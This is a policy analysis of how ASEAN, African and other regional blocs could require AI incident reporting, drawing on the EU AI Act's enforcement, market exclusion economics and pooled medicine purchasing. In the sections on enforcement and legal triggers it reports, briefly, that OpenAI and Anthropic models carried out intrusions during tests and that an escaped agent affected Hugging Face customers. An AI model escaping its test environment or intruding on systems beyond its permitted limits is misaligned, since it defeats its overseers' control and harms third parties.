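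Separate groups of ministers, each with its own senior officials, do most of ASEAN's work. The digital ministers produced the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which gives voluntary advice to companies that design or deploy AI, in February 2024 and extended it to generative AI the next year. The economic ministers handled the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), a treaty that covers some of the same subjects. A 72-hour rule might concern both groups and the ministers responsible for cybersecurity, and any government could hold it up in any of the three.

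The Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) is the best test of what ASEAN can do when its members want a binding text. Negotiations began in September 2023. On May 7, 2026, ministers told senior officials to resolve the remaining disputes, and the officials finished at a meeting from May 27 to 29, according to a statement issued the next day (ASEAN, 2026). All 11 members signed the agreement in Manila on November 14. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) describes it as the bloc's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, with common rules on trade, data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI.

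Singapore's trade ministry announced that DEFA would enter into force 180 days after signing, which would be mid-May 2027. That may be optimistic, since a Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld before the talks ended that the text would go through each member's domestic approval process and that the Philippines would have to ratify it. The 2019 agreement on electronic commerce, which DEFA replaces, took almost three years to enter into force after it was signed.

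It is also unclear how much DEFA requires on AI. 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026) reported from Taiwan that neither the Philippine and Malaysian news agencies nor Singapore's official page had given the text or the specific obligations by November 15. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, named three projects as possible priorities: digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents. Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027, and *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) reported that one of its main aims will be to help more businesses adopt AI. The chair has considerable influence over what a consensus organisation discusses, so a safety duty on developers would probably need another sponsor.

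Still, DEFA went from first talks to signature in just over three years, about as long as the EU took over the AI Act. ASEAN governments can evidently agree on binding rules at a reasonable speed when they expect to gain from them, but incident reporting offers no gain comparable to DEFA's. Ranosa-Joshi (2026), in *Asean’s economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*, reports that policymakers hope DEFA will help lift the region's digital economy to as much as $2 trillion by 2030, roughly twice what current trends would produce.

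The two smaller blocs, CARICOM and the Gulf Cooperation Council, resemble ASEAN more than the EU. Under CARICOM's treaty, a decision must go through each member's constitutional procedures before it creates rights or duties for people there. In the Gulf Cooperation Council, heads of state decide matters of substance unanimously, and each member puts the common laws into effect at home. The Gulf bloc has only six members, so fewer governments need to agree.

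### Who adopted the West African guidelines

In July 2026, news reports described a seemingly faster method. Six French-speaking countries (Benin, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea, Mali and Senegal) had adopted common guidelines for ethical, inclusive and responsible AI. Niyel, an advocacy organisation that had led the work, announced the adoption on July 6 on the sidelines of a United Nations meeting in Geneva, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework*.

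The guidelines contain seven principles, including transparency and digital sovereignty, and five strategic pillars, including data governance, training and regional cooperation. AI4D's *Six French-speaking African countries adopt a common framework* reports that Niyel started the discussions and guided them to the final text, with support from Canadian and British development funders. Researchers, technical experts and directors-general from the six digital ministries took part. Praise from Burkina Faso's minister for digital transition suggests that the governments see the guidelines as their own: "Through these guidelines, we are establishing a framework that reflects who we are."

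In August, Senegal went further and submitted the guidelines to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. The abstract in ITU's *Guidelines for ethical, inclusive and responsible artificial intelligence in French-speaking Africa* (2026) describes them as a reference framework that the six governments "co-developed" with research and regional institutions, with Niyel as facilitator.

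So governments contributed to the guidelines, but "adopted" is too strong if it suggests a legal act. None of these accounts mentions a decree, a cabinet decision or a parliamentary vote in any of the six countries. allAfrica's *Des parlementaires africains réfléchissent à la régulation de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that in September, members of parliament from Benin, Burkina Faso and Senegal were still comparing their countries' existing laws at a Dakar workshop, also organised by Niyel. The guidelines are best understood as a policy document that imposes no duty on developers. An advocacy group initiated it, ministry officials helped write it, and at least two governments have publicly endorsed it.

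### What an agreed position is worth

Most of the digital instruments that these governments have agreed are of this softer kind.

| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malabo Convention | Adopted June 2014 | Binds states that ratify | In force since June 2023, with 20 of 55 states |
| AfCFTA Protocol on Digital Trade | Adopted February 2024 | Binds states that ratify | Takes effect after 22 ratifications |
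| ASEAN guide on AI governance | February 2024 | Voluntary | Extended to generative AI in 2025 |
| AU Continental AI Strategy | July 2024 | Guidance | Depends on national action |
| Africa Declaration on AI | April 2025 | Political declaration | Depends on national action and funding |
| Guidelines of six West African countries | July 2026 | Guidance | Parliamentarians from three of the countries discussing laws |
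| ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement | Signed November 2026 | Binding once in force | Due in force May 2027 |

Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, argues that such documents can matter even without legal force, and presents the African Union's AI strategy as an example of how states can settle shared priorities and coordinate their positions before the final stages of international negotiations. Some evidence supports this. In February 2024, African leaders agreed a common position on how international law applies in cyberspace, though most of their governments had not yet ratified the Malabo Convention. Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024) calls the common position a significant development. ECDPM's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* credits South Africa and the African Union with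 successfully promoting ubuntu, an African principle of shared humanity, at the G20 summit.

Turobov (2025), in *Strategic paradox*, is more sceptical. He examined 99 African Union policy documents and statements from 2017 to 2024 and found that, apart from the AI strategy and a handful of directives, most were broader digital policies or communiqués with no binding mandate. The Union proposed a pan-African charter on ethical AI in 2018 and a working group to study a common African stance in 2019. Turobov accepts that announcing goals before the means exist can be a deliberate way to attract money and political will, but he doubts it can replace institutions that can enforce and fund those goals. Recent scores suggest the same problem. Africa averaged 21.79 out of 100 on the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, against 35 worldwide, and Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new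 global index warns* reports that the main difficulty is now turning agreed principles into policy.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because Spiniello is mainly concerned with negotiations between states. African governments hold 54 of the 193 seats in the United Nations General Assembly, so a position they agree on early can change a text that needs their votes. A developer doesn't need their votes but does care about losing sales, and a strategy that no regulator can enforce creates almost no risk of that. Spiniello herself accepts that European rules affect foreign firms because access to the European market is valuable.

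An agreed position could still help in bargaining if it were specific, because AI developers can meet one precise demand more easily than 55 different ones. A two-page African standard would probably do more for safety than another continental strategy if it set out what counts as a serious AI incident, what a notice must contain and who should receive it. National parliaments could also copy the standard.

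### Routes that need fewer governments

A bloc whose full procedure is too slow can let a few willing members go first. ASEAN's charter allows this for economic commitments if all members agree to the arrangement. DEFA has its own version, which Cepeda says lets countries that are ready start specific initiatives, such as freer data flows in one sector, while others join later. Gan said this would let ASEAN move faster than its slowest member.

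ASEAN would lose little bargaining power with developers if it went ahead without its slowest members. Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand, the Philippines, Vietnam and Malaysia produce more than nine-tenths of its output. The African Union's output is more spread out, but South Africa, Egypt, Nigeria and Kenya account for over a third of it. Either group of countries could also act outside its bloc without the bloc's permission.

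African governments already form such groups for other purposes. In July 2026, Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo backed ATLAS Umoja AI, a project to build AI that works in African languages, according to tech.africa's *Five African governments back African-language AI push*. The mobile industry association GSMA and four African companies also backed the project, which pools expertise and data but places no safety requirements on developers. Still, it shows that five digital ministries can agree on an AI project without waiting for the African Union's other 50 members.

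A smaller organisation could also pass a binding act. The speaker of the ECOWAS Parliament has called for a community legal framework on AI, according to Bold Scholar News' *ECOWAS Parliament moves to draft AI legal education framework*. But ECOWAS could not bind all six countries behind the West African guidelines, because Burkina Faso and Mali left it in January 2025. Nor could the West African Economic and Monetary Union, whose members share a currency and which can also issue directly applicable regulations, because Guinea has never been a member.

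All six did join OHADA, an organisation of 17 mostly French-speaking African states that harmonises business law. Its council of ministers adopts uniform acts, which apply directly in every member state and override conflicting national law. Companies can take cases to its court in Abidjan, and the council can add new subjects by unanimous vote. OHADA shows that African states will accept directly binding common law when they see a commercial reason for it, although it was not designed to regulate AI and its members are mostly small markets. The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa offers a precedent for enforcement. Its competition commission has reviewed mergers across the region since 2013 and can fine companies itself.

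The last route needs no regional institution. Several parliaments could pass the same law, with the same definition of an incident, 72-hour deadline and form. A developer could then build one reporting system for all of these countries. But each parliament can later amend its own version, and regulators may interpret identical words differently.

Identical laws can also reduce the fear of acting alone. Each law could take effect only once, say, eight other countries have passed the same text. No country would then face a developer's displeasure by itself, and a parliament could vote for the law without guessing what its neighbours will do. A country could still stay out and enjoy the benefits of the others' laws.

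## Setting conditions on access to a regional market

A market access condition is a requirement a developer must meet before it may sell or offer a model in a territory. The developer can comply, ignore the condition or leave the market, and the wording of the law affects which it chooses.

### From the trigger to the ban

Suppose several states pass the 72-hour rule on reporting AI incidents. The law must specify when it applies to a developer. Product laws usually apply once a company puts a product on the market. That would leave a gap here, because the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during tests, and a company may test a model before selling it. The states could close the gap by requiring any developer that sells a model in their territory to report incidents involving all its models, including unreleased ones.

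The law also has to say who must report. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales came through distributors such as Amazon and Google, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). If the seller had to report, the duty would often fall on a cloud company that knew nothing about the developer's tests. The law could instead require the developer to report, and bar distributors from selling models from unregistered developers.

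The regulator then needs proof that developers have met the conditions. If a developer must test its models, the regulator can ask for the test report or repeat some of the tests. Incident reporting is harder to check because the regulator cannot see what a developer leaves out. It can compare the developer's reports with those filed in other countries and protect employees who disclose unreported incidents.

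A large fine may deter a developer less than it seems to, because a developer with no office or bank account in a country would leave rather than pay more than it expects to earn there in future. Raising the maximum fine above that amount adds nothing, so the effective penalty in a small market is exclusion.

The easiest way for a government to exclude a developer is to order it to block local users, which the developer can do by internet address, phone number and billing address. If the developer refuses, the government can tell telecom companies to block the service, app stores to remove the app, banks to refuse payments and cloud companies to stop reselling the model.

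Southeast Asian governments have already used some of these methods. In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after users had it produce sexual images of real people. The three governments acted separately, without an ASEAN decision, and restored access within about a month, after receiving promises of better safeguards. It is hard to say how much the blocks contributed to this result, because the European Commission also opened a formal investigation into Musk's platform X over the same images that January, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

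### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act is the most developed market access condition for general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Stricter duties apply to models that may pose systemic risks, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their providers must evaluate them, report serious incidents, protect them against theft and reduce the risk of large-scale harms, which include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model.

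These duties cover most of what an African or Asian bloc might request, except tests in its own languages. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Under the code, developers have five days after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach to submit a first report, so the 72-hour rule would be stricter.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were on the first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on that list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

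The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). According to the law firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a developer to reduce risks. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market wherever the developer is based.

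Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act counts turnover in the previous financial year, which makes a large difference for fast-growing companies. Sacra puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.6 billion for 2025 and $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Its maximum fine would be about $138 million in 2026 and over $1 billion in 2027.

### The first four months of enforcement

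At the end of July, the Commission announced an enforcement team of 38 people, according to McNeil (2026) in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*. That is a small team for supervising the world's largest AI companies. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, called for at least 160 staff on general-purpose models by 2030.

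The Commission's AI Office, which is responsible for these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, says he found the office cooperative before August. In the requests, however, the office assumed that providers had already prepared their documents and either signed the code or met its terms by other means. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients, though he dates the letters to September 1.

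The Commission's tone sharpened in September, when a spokesman told reporters that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's intrusions. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The office's questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

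The investigation soon raised the question of what triggers the Act, which exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes from a test as having been put into service. A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which had customers there who were affected. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both positions and adds that Euronews described no finding of a breach.

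By late November the Commission had sent both developers a second round of questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which researchers and civil society groups urged the EU to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

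So the European Commission, the strongest regional regulator, had spent almost four months asking questions. The answers would be useful to an African government, and having to account for incidents in writing gives a developer a reason to keep better records. But nobody yet knows whether the Commission would remove a leading American model from the European market.

### Products that reached Europe late or not at all

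Italy tried excluding an AI developer from its market before the EU adopted the AI Act. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to their data being used in training. Italy obtained these changes alone, but it was enforcing a privacy law that applies across the EU, and OpenAI had reason to expect other regulators to follow.

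Other companies have withheld products from the EU. Meta announced in 2024 that it would not release its image-handling models there, and its 2025 licence for Llama 4 denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use such models. In June 2026 Apple kept its new Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the EU and gave no release date. Stan (2026) reports in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple complained regulators had rejected all its proposals under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

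Delays are also common. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) covers research that attributes them to privacy law. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) describes a delay that may have been unrelated to European rules, since Anthropic was limiting its strongest cybersecurity models to selected organisations everywhere.

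These cases show that companies will sometimes withhold products from a $20 trillion economy when they dislike the terms or cannot predict them, although none of the cases clearly involved the AI Act's safety duties. A bloc with a seventh of that output should expect companies to do this more often, and it can reduce the risk by making its demands short and precise.

### Whether European safety rules already protect other regions

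African and Asian governments might not need their own conditions if developers followed the European ones everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, which happens when a company finds it cheaper to apply the strictest large market's rules to all its products than to maintain several versions.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposing views on whether setting conditions on market access works for AI. Christoph (2026) argues that the EU's privacy law spread because companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. With AI, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents that come with it. It can give European customers a full risk assessment and everyone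 else the legal minimum, at little extra cost. Christoph suggests that frontier models may be an exception, because their developers may have to change the model itself to reduce risks, but only if the EU specifies its requirements early enough.

Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice all apply to the model itself. Because making a different model for each market is expensive, the code becomes a worldwide minimum standard for the companies that signed it.

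Each view fits some duties better than others.

| Duty | Can a developer limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Securing model weights and test environments | No |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | It can withhold the results elsewhere, but the test itself benefits everyone |
| Training a model to refuse dangerous requests | Only by maintaining two versions |
| Filters that screen requests and answers | Yes |
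| Incident notices | Yes |
| Documents and labels | Yes |

The row on filters is a problem for Iradukunda's argument, because much of a model's safety comes from the software around it, which a developer can easily vary. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, for example, share the same underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Sacra. Safeguards can also vary by location. During the Grok affair, X said it would block the generation of certain images of real people in places where those images were illegal.

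A bloc should therefore concentrate on the duties that Europe's rules will not extend to it. An African notice rule would give African response teams information they do not get now, whereas an African rule on securing model weights would mostly repeat a European one. Demands for information are also easy to meet, because a developer that has already written a risk assessment for the European Union could send a copy to the African Union with little extra work beyond removing any secrets.

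This approach depends on Europe enforcing its rules and on the developer selling the model there. A company that launches elsewhere first may release a model that has not yet met any European requirement.

### Where binding rules exist

Few governments outside Europe have imposed safety duties on developers. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 AI middle powers, meaning jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how models are sold, used or regulated. The 20 include the EU as well as France and Germany. The African countries are Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, and the only ASEAN member is Singapore.

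Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, five researchers searched official sources in each jurisdiction for laws, guidance, strategies and drafts covering general-purpose AI. They recorded individual provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing in an area. Outside experts were asked to check whether they had missed anything.

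Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas. Eleven covered all four, but only five had more than one provision in each. Only 22% of all provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions dealt with what people do with AI nearly four times as often as with what a system can do, so regulators usually have to wait for someone to misuse a system before they can act.

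The 22% figure should be read with some care because the researchers usually counted each section of a document as one provision, so a long voluntary guide could count for more than a short law. They also used AI models to help extract much of the material, and the paper is still a draft. The finding about evaluation duties is more reliable because it does not depend on how they divided the documents. However, it does not cover Southeast Asian countries outside the sample, such as Vietnam, which passed an AI law in December 2025.

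African countries may yet adopt binding duties. Schwab and colleagues say that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations for providers in their sample. If the two governments agreed on a common text before either passed its law, they would have the beginnings of a regional standard.

### Leicht's case against regulating developers from outside

The policy researcher Anton Leicht doubts that middle powers should try this. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, domestic rules in these countries only ever had a marginal effect on frontier development and are now counterproductive. He thinks the AI Act has faltered through repeated delays and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. Washington treats control over American AI as a strategic necessity, so international agreements will not bind it. Europe could once regulate foreign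 technology companies because few politicians were paying attention, but that is no longer true. He therefore recommends that middle powers govern how people use AI models.

In an essay on importing AI, Leicht argues that middle powers need access to foreign frontier models because they cannot afford to build their own. Companies with weaker models will lose customers to foreign rivals, and governments with weaker models will struggle against attackers who have better ones. He considers ordinary subscriptions unreliable because the developer can change the terms, so he wants governments to negotiate long-term supply agreements that protect them against price rises, rationing and being cut off. On this view, a country that threatens to exclude a developer is threatening to give up access it badly needs.

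Events since August answer part of this. The EU delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, but Lawfare points out that the delays did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Those powers took effect on schedule, and the Commission began using them within weeks. American politics has also shifted a little. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global agreement after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. But the Commission has not yet fined or restricted a frontier developer, so Leicht could still be right about how it will behave when the stakes are high.

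Schwab and colleagues reply that governments can close gaps in their own laws without first agreeing internationally on which capabilities to prohibit, though they do not claim to have refuted him. They also discuss a prediction in a Chatham House report that serious coordination will become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where existing institutions can support it. The Hugging Face intrusion crossed borders, but it was probably too small to change what most governments do.

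Leicht's objection is convincing for conditions that would keep a model out of the market for months or make the developer weaken it, but much less so for incident notices, which do not reduce the supply of AI. He also wants middle powers to build leverage and negotiate jointly, so he and advocates of safety conditions disagree mainly about what to ask for. A government could require incident notices in the same supply agreement that guarantees its access.

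### What developers earn in Africa and Southeast Asia

Whether a threat of exclusion works depends on what the developer would lose, and Anthropic's loss can be roughly estimated from its listing documents. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney. Sacra estimates that by the end of October 2026 Anthropic was earning $80 billion a year in annualized revenue. If the share has not changed, about $27 billion of that comes from abroad. Anthropic does not sell in China, and the other countries outside the United States have a combined economic output of roughly $67 trillion. The table divides the $27 billion among them in proportion to output.

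| Territory | Economic output | Anthropic's yearly revenue, if proportional |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | $20 trillion | $8.1 billion |
| ASEAN | $4 trillion | $1.6 billion |
| African Union | $3 trillion | $1.2 billion |
| Indonesia | $1.4 trillion | $560 million |
| Nigeria | $0.3 trillion | $120 million |

The figures for Africa are probably much too high, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from a small number of big customers. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers, each spending at least $100,000 a year, supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue over twelve months, an average of $2.2 million each. The other 40 million or so customers supplied the remaining 26%, or about $230 each. Losing one large customer therefore costs Anthropic as much as losing about 9,500 small ones, and Africa has few companies that spend on this scale. As a guess, a reasonable low estimate might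 be a quarter of the proportional figure for Nigeria and the African Union, and half for Indonesia and ASEAN, since Singapore in particular has many large firms.

Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of use was more than four times its share of population, Indonesia's was about a third and Nigeria's was a fifth. But Nigeria's income per person is less than a tenth of the world average, so Nigerians were using Claude more than their incomes would suggest. A developer that wants future customers may therefore care about Nigeria more than its current revenue there would suggest.

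The gap between users and revenue is probably wider for OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026. In September 2025 the company introduced a cheaper plan in Indonesia for 75,000 rupiah (about $4.50) a month, compared with $20 for its standard plan in the United States. If 20 million Indonesians used ChatGPT and one in twenty paid for the cheaper plan, OpenAI would collect $54 million a year and serve the other 19 million people for free. It has begun testing advertisements on its free and cheaper plans, which would increase its revenue from those users.

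Lost revenue also overstates lost profit, because a developer that loses customers can spend less on compute. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about 58 cents on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue, and some of that spending would continue if a country left. Half the lost revenue is therefore a fair guess at the lost profit, as long as no other customers are waiting for the capacity.

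### Ways round a ban

Users in an excluded country can often reach a model through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country by sending their traffic through a server there. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied this during Italy's ChatGPT ban, using work records for more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while interest in tools for evading the ban rose.

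A bloc that bans a model probably keeps most of its leverage even if people can evade the ban with VPNs. A student can pay for a subscription through a VPN, but a bank is unlikely to run its customer service on a model that its government has banned. Since large customers supply most of Anthropic's revenue, a ban that only businesses and ministries obeyed would still cut off most of the company's revenue from the region. The ban would do almost nothing to protect people from a dangerous model, however, because criminals could also use VPNs.

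Open-weight models are a more serious problem. A developer that gives its model away loses little when a country bans downloads, and copies on other websites would remain available. Other companies can also serve the model from abroad, as American hosting firms such as Fireworks do by selling access to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot. A recall order from the EU would not remove copies that people have already downloaded. The AI Act exempts open-weight models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risks, but the EU can enforce that exception only before release or against companies that host the model in Europe.

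If closed developers must obey a condition that open-weight developers can ignore, users might also move to models with weaker safeguards. A bloc could limit this by putting some duties on local companies that host or adapt open-weight models. These companies can test the models they install and report problems, although they cannot report accidents in Moonshot's laboratories.

A bloc that threatens a closed developer can use open-weight models as an alternative. But Leicht warns against relying on them, because they are usually a generation behind and Chinese companies might stop releasing their best models once other countries depend on them.

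### Nigeria and Indonesia

Under the earlier test, a developer gives in when q × V > C + D, where V is the profit at stake. For Anthropic, V is an estimated $15–60 million a year in Nigeria and $140–280 million in Indonesia, compared with $150–600 million for the whole African Union and $400–800 million for ASEAN.

The next table shows how high Anthropic would have to estimate the chance of exclusion before complying with each demand. The yearly compliance costs are invented: $2 million for incident notices, $20 million for safety tests in several regional languages and $200 million for a change to the model or its release date. The table assumes that no other country copies the demand.

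| Territory | Incident notices | Tests in regional languages | Change to the model or its release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3–13% | At least 33%; impossible on the low estimate | Impossible |
| African Union | 0.3–1.3% | 3–13% | At least 33%; impossible on the low estimate |
| Indonesia | 0.7–1.4% | 7–14% | At least 71%; impossible on the low estimate |
| ASEAN | 0.3–0.5% | 2.5–5% | 25–50% |

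Nigeria could plausibly get developers to send it incident notices without partners, because it has excluded a large American company before. It suspended Twitter in June 2021 and lifted the suspension seven months later, after announcing that the company had agreed to register locally, appoint a representative and pay taxes. Many Nigerians kept using Twitter through VPNs, and in 2022 the ECOWAS court ruled the suspension unlawful. A statute that clearly stated when a company could be excluded and allowed appeals would give a future threat a firmer legal basis. Leverage alone probably would not get a developer to fund tests in Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo unless Nigeria had partners, because the developer is unlikely to think exclusion probable enough.

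Indonesia is in a stronger position, with several times the revenue and more recent experience. Besides blocking Grok, it banned sales of the iPhone 16 in October 2024 because Apple had not met its local content rules. It lifted the ban the next year after Apple promised new investment. A developer would therefore have good reason to believe an Indonesian threat. But Indonesia used access to its market to get factories from Apple, which suggests it might prefer to ask AI developers for investment rather than safety measures.

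Indonesia might do better alone than through ASEAN if it wants only incident notices or language tests. To agree to language tests, a developer would need to see a 7–14% chance of being excluded from Indonesia, but only a 2.5–5% chance of being excluded from all of ASEAN. However, ten other governments would have to agree to the ASEAN exclusion, and a developer might put the chance of that below 2.5%. For a demand as costly as changing a model, Indonesia would need the other large Southeast Asian markets to join it. Joint action would be harder still for the African Union, since it has far more members and each would have to act for itself.

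These calculations may be too pessimistic about Anthropic. Its *Form S-1* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation that must weigh shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. Such a company might send incident notices to Abuja or Jakarta simply because it was asked to. The calculations may also be too optimistic, because they leave out the risk that the United States would respond to a ban on an American model with tariffs.

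## Buying together: what pooled medicine purchasing shows and what carries over to AI

Governments can also put conditions on what they buy for themselves. Refusing a contract is a smaller threat than exclusion but a more believable one, and it requires no new law.

In pooled procurement, several buyers purchase through a single negotiation, contract or agent. Governments have bought medicines this way since the 1970s, and their experience is probably the best available guide to what a bloc could get from AI developers by buying together.

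### From shared price lists to a common fund

Health officials usually distinguish four forms of pooling.

| Form | What the countries do together | What each country still does alone |
|---|---|---|
| Informed buying | Share prices and suppliers' records | Chooses suppliers, negotiates and pays |
| Coordinated buying | Also research the market and plan their purchases together | Negotiates and pays |
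| Group contracting | Choose suppliers and negotiate prices | Places and pays for its own orders |
| Central contracting | Use a common agent to run tenders and sign contracts, sometimes with its own fund | Estimates its needs and repays the agent |

Informed buying costs little and doesn't commit members to anything. African digital ministries could begin by showing each other their contracts with AI developers, if confidentiality clauses allow it. But suppliers give their best terms for orders they can count on, so a pool usually gets better terms as its members give up more control.

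### How the Americas buy vaccines

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the World Health Organization's regional office for the Americas, runs the best-known central contracting scheme. PAHO's members set up a regional immunisation programme in 1977 and two years later asked for a Revolving Fund to supply it (PAHO, 2026). The Revolving Fund and a sister fund for medicines together served 41 countries and territories in 2024. PAHO's *2024 Milestones* (2026) reports purchases of more than $800 million that year.

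A purchase of measles vaccine would go roughly like this:

1. Each health ministry estimates how many doses it will need next year.
2. PAHO adds up the estimates and invites manufacturers to bid.
3. It agrees yearly terms with the winning suppliers, normally at one price per dose for every participating country.
4. It sends the suppliers a purchase order for each ministry's share.
5. It pays the suppliers, and each ministry has 60 days to repay it without interest.

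PAHO (2020) lists this credit line among the fund's benefits. Many treasuries release money in instalments, and the credit lets a ministry take delivery in April even if its next instalment comes in May.

To join PAHO's pool, a country must also have a line for vaccines in its national budget and appoint a manager for its immunisation programme, according to PAHO's *RF Operating Procedures* (2008). A pool for AI services would need a similar budget rule, since a developer has little reason to negotiate over licences that no ministry has budgeted for.

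The fund's contracts have also contained a lowest-price clause. If a manufacturer sells the same vaccine to anyone else for less, it must give the fund that lower price. This protects countries that cannot see what others pay, but it discourages manufacturers from giving very poor countries a discount, because middle-income buyers such as Argentina would get the discount too. PAHO has therefore waived the clause for some newer vaccines that Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, buys for the poorest countries.

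An AI contract could apply the same idea to safety information by requiring the developer to send the bloc a copy of any test report or incident notice it gives another government. This would take little extra work for a developer that already reports to the European Commission. But it would also have the same side effect, since a developer might tell the UK's AI Security Institute less if it had to share every confidential finding with 55 more governments.

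### A pool of small islands

Nine small island states and territories in the eastern Caribbean have pooled their medicine purchases since the late 1980s. Their health ministries agreed to buy the selected medicines only through the pool, and they standardised dosages and pack sizes so that suppliers could bid for fewer, larger orders. Each kept an account at the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank, which paid the suppliers in foreign currency. Unit prices fell by about half in the first purchasing round.

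The nine members have well under a million people between them, so their size can't have given them much leverage over drug companies. Competitive bids and reliable payment probably explain more of the discount.

A shared currency and central bank made that payment system possible. In *The How of Pooled Procurement*, Barton, Berger and Clark (2022) observe that successful pools tend to have closely integrated money and public finances, and a common culture, language and approach to government. Neither the African Union nor ASEAN fits that description. The West African Economic and Monetary Union comes closer, since its eight members share a central bank and seven of them use French in government. Its market is small, but the islands were also a small market when they pooled their purchasing.

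### The African vaccine order of 2021

African governments pooled their purchases on a much larger scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2021 the African Vaccine Acquisition Trust, which the African Union had created for the purpose, ordered 220 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's single-dose vaccine, with an option on another 180 million. The African Export-Import Bank (Afreximbank) guaranteed up to $2 billion, so the company did not have to rely on each government's ability to pay.

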